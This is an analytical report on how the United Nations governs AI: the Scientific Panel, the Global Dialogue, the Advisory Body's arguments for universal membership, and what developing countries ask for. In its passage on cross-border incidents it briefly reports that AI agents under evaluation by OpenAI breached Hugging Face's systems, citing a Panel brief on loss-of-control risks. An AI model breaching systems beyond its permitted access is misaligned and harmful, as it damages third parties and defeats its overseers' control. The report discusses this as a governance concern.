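# Inclusion-First Governance of AI Through the United Nations

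## The United Nations bodies that deal with AI, and how they came about

The United Nations has two main bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess research on AI for every member state. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should manage AI. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both bodies in August 2025.

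The UN's AI bodies reflect the inclusion-first view, which holds that AI governance should start from universal membership, help for poorer countries and fair access to the technology. Many developing-country governments, UN agencies, human rights lawyers and AI ethics advocates hold this view. Supporters of rival views would start with the few states that build the most powerful systems.

### Terms, and the two approaches

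Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year can be ordinary two years later. Companies train and run these systems with compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Few companies can pay for enough of it, and most of those are American or Chinese. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from frontier AI, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it.

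The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. At the UN, most of them negotiate together as the Group of 77 and China (G77 and China), which now has 134 members despite its name. They worry about the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to use, build and shape AI. To close it, they ask for capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, institutions, data and computing it needs to use, develop and govern AI. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a July 2024 resolution of the UN General Assembly, lists training courses, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms" as forms of capacity-building. Because the terms must be mutually agreed, the owner of a technology can refuse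 to transfer it or can set a price.

Governments can cooperate on AI in a universal forum, open to every state on formally equal terms, or in a small group, usually made up of states that build or closely oversee advanced AI, which settle matters among themselves. Diplomats also call these small groups clubs, and the approach minilateral cooperation. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies, both have small-group AI processes. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, counts them among the "comparatively exclusive forums" in which international AI governance has mainly developed so far.

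The AI summits are harder to classify because a single government hosts each one and the emphasis changes with the host. Oweke (2026) traces these changes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park gave governments a shared vocabulary for frontier risk, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a commitment to link the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the European Union. The focus moved to investment and adoption in Paris in 2025, and the hosts of the 2026 summit in New Delhi tried to put the Global South at the centre. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for the G77 and China, thinks the UN's advantage is its legitimacy, since it is the only platform on which every country can take part.

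But a forum that includes everyone has trouble agreeing on more than the lowest common denominator, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out. This problem affected the two UN bodies well before they first met.

### From UNESCO to the Global Digital Compact, 2021 to 2024

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took the first step. Its member states asked for a global text on AI ethics in November 2019 and adopted one on 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is based on human rights, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Its preamble states that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", a complaint that recurs in nearly every later UN text.

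On 26 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months to propose institutions for governing AI. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, and served in a personal capacity. They worked quickly by UN standards, publishing an interim report in under two months and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* argued that every state needs a place in AI governance, and proposed a scientific panel and a universal dialogue.

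While the experts were writing, the two leading AI powers each took a resolution to the General Assembly. The United States' resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. The American representative told the Assembly that her country had consulted more than 120 others on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China followed on 1 July with resolution 78/311, on capacity-building. (The first figure in a resolution's number is the Assembly's yearly session, which opens in September. The 78th ran from 2023 to 2024.)

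China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one, which had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said the two were complementary, with the American one "more general" and his own about capacity. In both, states resolve to bridge the AI divide. The Chinese text has more detail on what poorer countries lack, and in it states also declare that all members should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI.

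The resolutions committed member states to very little. Neither is binding, and in 78/311 member states only encouraged more financing and technical assistance, without setting a sum or a deadline. The language of inclusion was also useful to Beijing in its own dispute with the United States. Member states called in the text for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu used his press appearance that day to attack a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, which in his view did not foster such an environment.

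On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, and annexed the *Global Digital Compact* to it. Most of the Compact concerns digital technology in general. For example, states promise to work on connecting the 2.6 billion people who are still offline. Its fifth and last objective is the international governance of AI, under which member states committed to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Compact's first principle is inclusion, and states describe the participation of all countries and other stakeholders as the Compact's "cornerstone". In another principle they write that countries can take a fair part in the digital economy only if governments deal with "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", which is stronger than anything in the two resolutions on AI.

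States also agreed to limit the Compact to the non-military domain, as they had in the capacity-building resolution and would again for the Panel and the Dialogue. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, but it leaves military uses of frontier AI, one of the things governments most fear from one another, outside the mandate of both new bodies.

### How the negotiators weakened the outcome

The Compact left open how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, and Costa Rica and Spain led the talks in New York to settle this. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* dates the first informal consultation to 17 January 2025 and the first full draft to 19 March, and records five readings of that draft by 12 May. Four revised drafts followed.

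Negotiators disagreed most over what the process should produce. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, compares the drafts. In the third revision, of 24 June, the process was to end in a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The fourth, of 17 July, replaced the resolution with a declaration, which governments would still have had to negotiate. The final text drops the declaration and provides only for "common understandings on priority areas", to come out of consultations that the chairs of the second Dialogue will hold. A resolution is a formal act of the Assembly, but common understandings have no fixed form or legal standing, so within about two months the negotiators had given up any guarantee of a formal result.

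That compromise secured consensus, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the speeches. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should take this for a retreat on capacity-building or real participation. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the adoption by consensus. The United States let the AI resolution pass, though it was plainly willing to stand alone, since at the same meeting it demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

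### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains the rules for both bodies. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for the Panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The Secretary-General must weigh expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

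The Panel's main product is an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report what researchers know about how well a certain kind of safety test works, for example, but could not tell governments to require the test. The rule follows from the fact that the Panel's 40 members speak for no state and answer to no electorate. It presumably also helps governments with opposite policies to accept the same report, since accepting the evidence does not oblige them to act on it. Members may also write shorter briefs on single topics, and the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

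To protect the Panel's independence, candidates must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after appointment. UN staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves its findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the first call, in September and October 2025. Guterres published his list of 40 people on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that it included two people from the United States and others from countries as different as Iran, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal and Uganda. Nineteen of the 40 are women.

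The Panel's appointment was contested. At that February meeting, the Assembly filled two seats on a different UN body without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour.

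The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try "to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection is wrong about the Panel itself and makes more sense as a worry about what it might lead to. The United States had sharply changed its position since March 2024, when, under a different president, it brought an AI resolution to the Assembly. American opposition matters more than the vote count suggests because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

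Ukraine's reason was narrower. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who he said had helped manage a leading Russian state-owned bank. His objection reflects a tension in the Panel's design, since members serve as individuals but governments may nominate them.

The states that welcomed the Panel wanted different things from it. China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The European Union, joined by Australia, Canada, South Korea and others, stressed scientific excellence and independence, and the British delegate wanted the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement. Guterres described the Panel's purpose in terms close to the inclusion-first view. Newsday quoted him as saying that it would let all states, "regardless of their technological capacity", take part "on an equal footing".

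The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. On 3 March they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets only once a year, for two days at most, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting has a plenary with a segment for high-level government speakers, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic sessions. The resolution sets out seven themes, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, capacity gaps, open-source models, and whether different countries' rules can work together. The President of the General Assembly picks two co-chairs for each meeting,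 again one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

An ordinary Dialogue produces a summary written by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so it does not bind them. The Dialogue cannot set standards, adopt a treaty or enforce anything. States can use it to compare approaches and look for partners. They can also put a position on the record in front of all the others, which may matter a good deal to a small country that is not invited into exclusive groups of states.

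Funding is a weakness for both bodies. Member states asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", meaning without a new budget. For the rest, including travel support for people from developing countries, they rely on voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. A forum meant to include everyone therefore depends partly on donors to bring its poorest participants.

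Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reports that the President of the General Assembly opened the process at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. The first full Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September.

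### What comes next

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly's President appointed its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. Their job is harder than the first pair's because they are responsible for the "common understandings" that survived the 2025 negotiations. They must consult governments, try to agree on which areas of AI governance come first, and pass the result to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

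At that review the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution schedules the review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, but sources differ on the date. Oweke, writing before the Geneva meeting, expected it between October 2027 and August 2028. The UN's account of the Panel gives the year as 2027. The most recent source, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), published in November, gives September 2027. If that date is right, governments will have about four months between the New York meeting and the review.

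According to Oweke, member states could renew the two bodies as they are, give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, open talks on an international legal instrument on AI, or judge the whole effort ineffective and close it down. Guterres will have left office by the time they decide. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note that he is stepping down after ten years, at what they consider a critical moment for AI governance. If member states keep the Panel and its present rules, the next list of 40 names will come from his successor.

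## The Advisory Body's case for universal membership

Most of the design of the Panel and the Dialogue comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It is probably also the fullest official statement of the inclusion-first view. The Body's members declared their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report but did not have to endorse every point, and its reasoning is scattered across a hundred pages.

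### From a borderless technology to a universal forum

The Advisory Body starts from the fact that AI's inputs and effects cross borders. Minerals for the hardware and data for training come from all over the world, and companies deploy the same general-purpose system in many countries. AI concentrates wealth and power in a few places, but it can cause harm anywhere.

A government can regulate how people use an AI system on its territory, but it has little control over a foreign developer's earlier choices about data, training and safeguards. The Advisory Body thinks that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over the eventual uses of AI than most countries acting alone, because the companies can reduce a risk before anyone else uses the product.

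International arrangements ought to make up for this, but the Advisory Body finds gaps in their representation, coordination and implementation. Most countries have no part in the main forums. The forums are poorly coordinated, and no global mechanism connects the various standards bodies, research projects and training programmes. Governments and companies make promises that nobody checks, and many countries lack the computing, data and trained people to put AI to good use. The UN's own rules are also fragmented. The Advisory Body counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding but all in need of interpretation, and 29 further documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

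The Advisory Body concludes from these gaps that rules made by a few countries are unfair to the rest and work less well, so every state needs to be included. It concedes that small groups made sense early on, when governments were still experimenting and some were more comfortable with the technology than others. But it thinks universal membership becomes more important as governance matures.

The facts about borders are hard to dispute, but they show only that countries have to cooperate, not that all 193 have to. Money laundering crosses borders too, and the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to deal with it in 1989. The Task Force has no founding treaty and relies on peer review, yet countries and companies well outside the G7 follow its recommendations because ignoring them damages their reputation. The Advisory Body cites it as a model. So the case for universal membership rests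 on the claims about fairness and effectiveness, which are independent of each other. Those excluded from a small group could complain that they weren't consulted even if it governed AI perfectly, and its rules might fail even if nobody minded being left out.

### The argument from fairness

The Advisory Body argues that leaving AI governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would impose the technology's effects on most people "without their having any say". This argument takes the old democratic idea that people should have a part in decisions that affect them and applies it to states.

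Exclusion also causes practical problems. The Advisory Body lists subjects that matter to some regions but get little attention in the major initiatives, including access to compute, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. Its poll of experts found that Western respondents and others saw the risks differently. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and everyone else pays to adapt. For example, if the states that write a safety test run it only in English, a government in Dakar that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in Wolof would have to pay for its own test. Early advantages also compound, so the winning standard may simply be the one that came first.

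All this gives excluded countries a real grievance, but it supports something less than universal membership of a UN forum. One reason is that governments don't always represent the people AI affects. One seat per state gives Tuvalu the same formal weight as India, and it gives no representation to a minority whose government ignores it. The Advisory Body tried to address this by including civil society and companies in its proposed dialogue, but it is doubtful so far whether that works. Participants in discussions that the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, reported from Geneva agreed that multilateral AI governance had created platforms for exchange. But they also thought it had failed to show how their contributions shaped outcomes, or to get past "symbolic inclusion".

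The Advisory Body says that a handful of private developers make the decisions. A minister who speaks at the Dialogue still has no part in a company's decision to release a model. Fairness is therefore a better argument for a universal forum with the power to make decisions than for one that only hosts discussion, though discussion can put a neglected subject on the agenda. The fairness argument also applies better to general rules than to technical arrangements. If two governments agree to share test results, a third that is barely affected has no obvious claim to join them.

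### The argument from effectiveness

The Advisory Body also claims that AI governance "must span the globe to be effective". It gives several reasons, some better than others.

One argument is that universal rules would prevent a race to the bottom. Strict rules on safety or data make development more expensive, so a company can threaten to move somewhere laxer, and governments that fear this weaken their rules. If the same rules applied everywhere, the company would have nowhere laxer to move. The argument is stronger for activities that can move easily. Collecting and processing training data can move fairly easily, and the Advisory Body expects countries to undercut one another there. Training a frontier model is much harder to move because it needs so much compute. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) cite figures from the UN's telecommunications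 agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such data centres.

For now, a race to the bottom on frontier safety would mostly be between companies in the United States and China. An agreement between those two countries could stop most of it without the other 191 UN members, who could not stop it on their own.

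The Advisory Body's argument about incidents has held up better. It argued that decisions about one AI system often span several jurisdictions, so detecting and responding to failures must span them too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a brief on the breach, warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The breach is direct evidence only that a failure can spread from one organisation to another, but it is plausible to infer that one could also spread between countries.

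Nobody knows in advance where a runaway or misused AI system will do damage. A warning network that covered only the developers' own countries would leave out many possible victims, which is a good reason to make it universal. The Advisory Body compares it to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. But stopping the AI system depends mainly on the developer, the developer's government and whoever runs the computers involved, so the case for universal membership is much stronger for sharing warnings than for control.

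The last reason is that AI spreads. As it does, the Advisory Body expects the "illusion" that any group of states could control it to fade. That claim is too simple, but the Advisory Body refines it in a footnote, observing that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. If that is right, only a few companies will build the most advanced systems, but each ability they develop will later become cheap enough for many others. A small group could therefore govern the newest systems and still lose control of older abilities. Some of these, such as expert help with making a weapon, remain just as dangerous when they become cheap. A small group can delay their spread and use the time to prepare, but after that a prohibition needs support almost everywhere. The Advisory Body makes the same point in the footnote about "red lines" in general, comparing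 them to the ban on human cloning.

Broad membership has commercial advantages too. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raise their costs. The Body's preferred example is aviation, where common rules let a plane from New York land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

Small groups are not always stable. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the Bletchley summit in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. The UN at least has a fixed membership, although that does not guarantee support, as the American vote against the Panel showed. Including every country also takes longer. Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

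### The 118 countries

For its best-known piece of evidence, the Advisory Body checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven states had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

The sample consists of:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a group of large economies, both from 2019
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group
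- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023
- a G7 ministers' statement of December 2023
- the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024

The regional breakdown uses the UN's own groups. "Western European and Others" includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
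|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The seven countries at the top are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, no country outside the G7 can score seven out of seven. The top number therefore results from the choice of sample and does not measure how exclusive the other six initiatives are.

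The figure of 118 is more informative, because a country had to join only one of the seven initiatives to be excluded from it. The 75 countries that did so include every Western state and all but one of the Eastern European states, but only six of Africa's 54. This pattern is far too regular to be an accident of the sample.

The figure of 118 countries depends on what the Advisory Body counted, however. It left out UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Had it included them, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative, since UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation and the American-led resolution passed the Assembly without a vote. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how inclusive the forums outside the UN are, but it makes the count poor evidence that 118 countries have no part in AI governance at all.

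The Advisory Body also excluded regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It did not count a country as a participant in an initiative merely because the European Union or the African Union had joined. Its sample of seven initiatives is also small. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital policy and human rights organisation, found more than 50 active international initiatives in October 2023, nearly a quarter of them from the UN system. China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc, have since held an AI cooperation forum, one of many initiatives listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A sample with more initiatives led from outside the West would probably produce a different map.

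The Advisory Body measured participation by counting endorsements of documents, but a country can endorse a text it had little part in writing, or follow the OECD principles without endorsing them. Some of the seven initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention, are open to more countries, though the Advisory Body doubts that this brings countries in quickly enough. It also acknowledges that the initiatives "are not always directly comparable".

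The count is good evidence that the main forums outside the UN had narrow membership, and that Africa, Asia and Latin America were mostly outside them. It cannot show whether those forums would have written better rules with 118 more members.

People who repeat the number tend to leave out these limits. Even the Advisory Body's own press release for its final report (2024) describes the 118 as "missing entirely". In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij wrote that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives, although the count stops in May 2024 and the General Assembly had since created two universal bodies.

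The Geneva Dialogue has at least broadened attendance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to have all 193 member states at the same table. All 193 were invited, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. If all of those were UN members, 30 members stayed away and at least 88 of the 118 attended.

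### The seven recommendations and what became of them

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, meant to work together. Governments have acted on them very unevenly.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts who write a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | In place |
| Policy dialogue | A meeting twice a year to compare policies and share news of serious incidents | In place, but once a year |
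| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, with debate about their quality and gaps | Partly in place, mainly as a database |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres that offer training, compute and data | Unfinished; analysts were still proposing similar links in January 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | Pooled money, compute and models for countries that cannot get them otherwise | Unfinished; a similar fund was still a proposal in January 2026 |
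| Global AI data framework | Shared principles and model contracts for training data | Not in place; the UN has a wider process on data governance |
| AI office | A small unit under the Secretary-General to support the other six | Partly in place, inside a broader digital office |

The Panel is the closest match to what the Advisory Body proposed. Its size is within the suggested range of 30 to 50 members. Its preliminary report has the breadth the Advisory Body wanted, covering seven domains from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its brief on the Hugging Face breach is the kind of special report on an emerging risk that the Advisory Body envisaged. However, universal backing also creates tension. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*,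 Oweke argues that governments want assessments that take account of politics while scientists need freedom from it, and that institutions like the Panel decline if they fail to balance the two.

ITU and two other international standards bodies proposed a shared database in October 2024. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now covers more than 870 standards and related publications, some still in development. IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers that contributed over 100 standards, credits the Advisory Body with prompting it. The database helps people find standards, but it does not settle what "fairness" or "safety" should mean in them. The Advisory Body had complained that such terms lack agreed definitions, and wanted the exchange to host debate about those definitions too. The organisations can now hold that debate at international standards summits.

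The Advisory Body wanted a dedicated AI office. The closest the UN has is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which succeeded the Secretary-General's technology envoy on 1 January 2025. Its website, including the page for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, lists AI governance alongside the Global Digital Compact and digital public infrastructure, so AI is one of several subjects it covers.

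Progress is slowest on the recommendations that would move resources. In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij were still suggesting that the UN link regional centres, share compute and set up a voluntary trust fund, so a full network and fund were probably not yet running. States used the Compact to ask for a UN working group on data governance, a subject that covers more than AI training data. A working group also falls short of the framework of principles and model contracts that the Advisory Body described.

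Governments have adopted the ideas that cost little and bound nobody. This is a problem for the Advisory Body's argument because representation was only one of the three gaps it identified. A country can now attend the Dialogue and read the Panel's findings but still lack the people and computers to do much with either. The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting similarly found that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Their summary appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

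### Why a network and not an agency

Guterres had invited the Advisory Body to go further, under terms of reference that said its final report could give detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The members considered such an agency and decided against it for now, but they named conditions under which states should reconsider.

The Advisory Body's reasons were partly political. During its consultations it found little support among member states for an expensive new organisation, and it wanted proposals the UN could carry out within about a year. It also thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. There was also a legal obstacle, since inspectors would have to check compliance with treaty obligations on AI, and states had not accepted any.

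The members also doubted that older agencies were good models. People often compare AI with nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency offers states an attractive bargain in which they accept safeguards against weapons and get help with peaceful uses. But nuclear programmes depend on specific materials and on infrastructure that governments largely control, while AI is harder to delimit and private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The Advisory Body also expected AI-based weapons to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons. It found the aviation and shipping agencies imperfect models too, because civilian planes and ships are easy to tell from military ones, while civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are not. Those agencies also rely on national regulators that already have the necessary expertise.

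The Advisory Body proposed a network, with a small UN office as the "glue" between existing organisations. It expected a single office to cost less than separate support for each new body, and to adapt more easily when the technology changed. This proposal is closer to the views of some of its critics than the term "global governance" suggests. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance premature, and prefers the present mix of decentralised initiatives because they can adapt quickly. The Advisory Body did not want to replace that mix either, so the disagreement is about whether the mix needs the UN at its centre.

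The choice was sensible given what states would accept, but it fits poorly with the argument from effectiveness. If countries do undercut one another on safety, a yearly meeting and a database of standards will not stop them; only obligations that states could check and enforce would. The Advisory Body chose not to ask for those yet. Its light network is better suited to the more modest aims of sharing evidence, passing on warnings and giving more countries a voice. Member states have not settled the question since. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

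## What developing-country governments want from AI governance

Developing-country governments make many of the same arguments as the Advisory Body, but they care most about who gets to build and use AI. They value a seat in the forum largely because it might help them do both. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation read out the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), in which the bloc calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc wants to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology.

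### Why they want AI at the United Nations

Oweke, the G77's lead negotiator according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, thinks many countries have learned from other fields that joining after the rules are written puts them at a disadvantage.

Developing countries want to take part in AI governance early, before they depend on technology and rules they had no hand in making. In tax and debt, they had little say at the start and are now trying to undo arrangements that others have settled into. The OECD brokered a "two-pillar" deal on how countries share the right to tax multinational companies. Many developing countries consider the deal unfair and are pursuing a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation at the UN to correct it. Creditors have largely shaped the international debt system, and indebted countries now want a borrowers'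 platform to counter them.

The comparison is persuasive about timing but less so about bargaining power. A government that dislikes a tax deal can still tax a company that earns money in its territory, and a large debtor can threaten to default. A country that rents its computing power from a foreign company has no threat as strong. It has data, users and perhaps minerals, but AI companies can probably do without any one small country's share. That is a good reason to negotiate as a bloc of 134 countries. But a UN vote can't prevent dependence if a country has no technology of its own to fall back on.

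This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the United States abruptly imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American AI company Anthropic. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that the controls caused massive disruption for companies and governments abroad that used the models. Taking part in the UN talks did not protect those governments. A second supplier or a model they could run on their own machines would have helped.

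The African Union had taken a similar position in its Continental AI Strategy, which its member states endorsed in July 2024. The strategy treats AI mainly as a means of African development and calls for home-grown skills, data and infrastructure. African researchers have modest expectations of the UN process. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares the Dialogue to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy that makes no rules but influences what governments discuss. Research ICT Africa hopes that states will agree on some non-binding norms and, with luck, resolutions. The hope for resolutions looks optimistic, given that negotiators deleted the promised resolution in 2025.

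The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a declaration in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that also put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, cited it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He told the other leaders that Brazil had also joined China's plan for an AI organisation and was talking to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7. But he said that "none of these forums replaces the universality of the United Nations", according to the translated transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026).

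### What they are asking for

The G77's most detailed list of requests is in its statement of 8 May 2026, from a preparatory session in New York. The group asks for access to computing resources, good datasets and foundational models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products), on terms that are "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". It also asks for help with electricity and broadband, without which the rest is of little use. In New Delhi, Lula also linked AI to electricity access, citing estimates that 660 million people will still lack electricity in 2030.

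The bloc wants more than training courses to build skills. In Geneva it asked donors to support universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, and to make capacity-building a "permanent pillar" of international cooperation. The May statement adds that recipient countries should decide what they need. This complaint is as much about aid in general as about AI, since a donor that chooses the subject of a course may teach people to use its own products.

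Data is more contentious. Lula argued that a few conglomerates take data from Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without creating equivalent value or income there. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, proposed a framework for AI training data that respects "data sovereignty", meaning a country's control over data from its territory. The G77 wants governments to treat data as a strategic asset for development rather than merely a commodity. If governments applied that view strictly, however, each country might keep its data at home, and AI systems trained elsewhere would serve that country even worse.

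Developers train AI systems mostly on data from a few languages and cultures, and the G77 fears that this will erode other languages and cultures. It asks for multilingual systems, local datasets, and support for indigenous knowledge. A language with few speakers is a small market for companies, so this may be the demand for which public money is hardest to replace.

The largest request is for technology transfer. In the 2024 resolution on capacity-building, states had agreed only to transfers on "mutually agreed terms". On 8 May 2026 the G77 asked for "fair and equitable terms", and in a statement on 13 May it asked for "concessional and preferential terms", which presumably means below the market price. Neither phrase specifies what an owner would have to hand over. Most of the technology belongs to private companies, so a government could agree to the principle and still have little to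 transfer.

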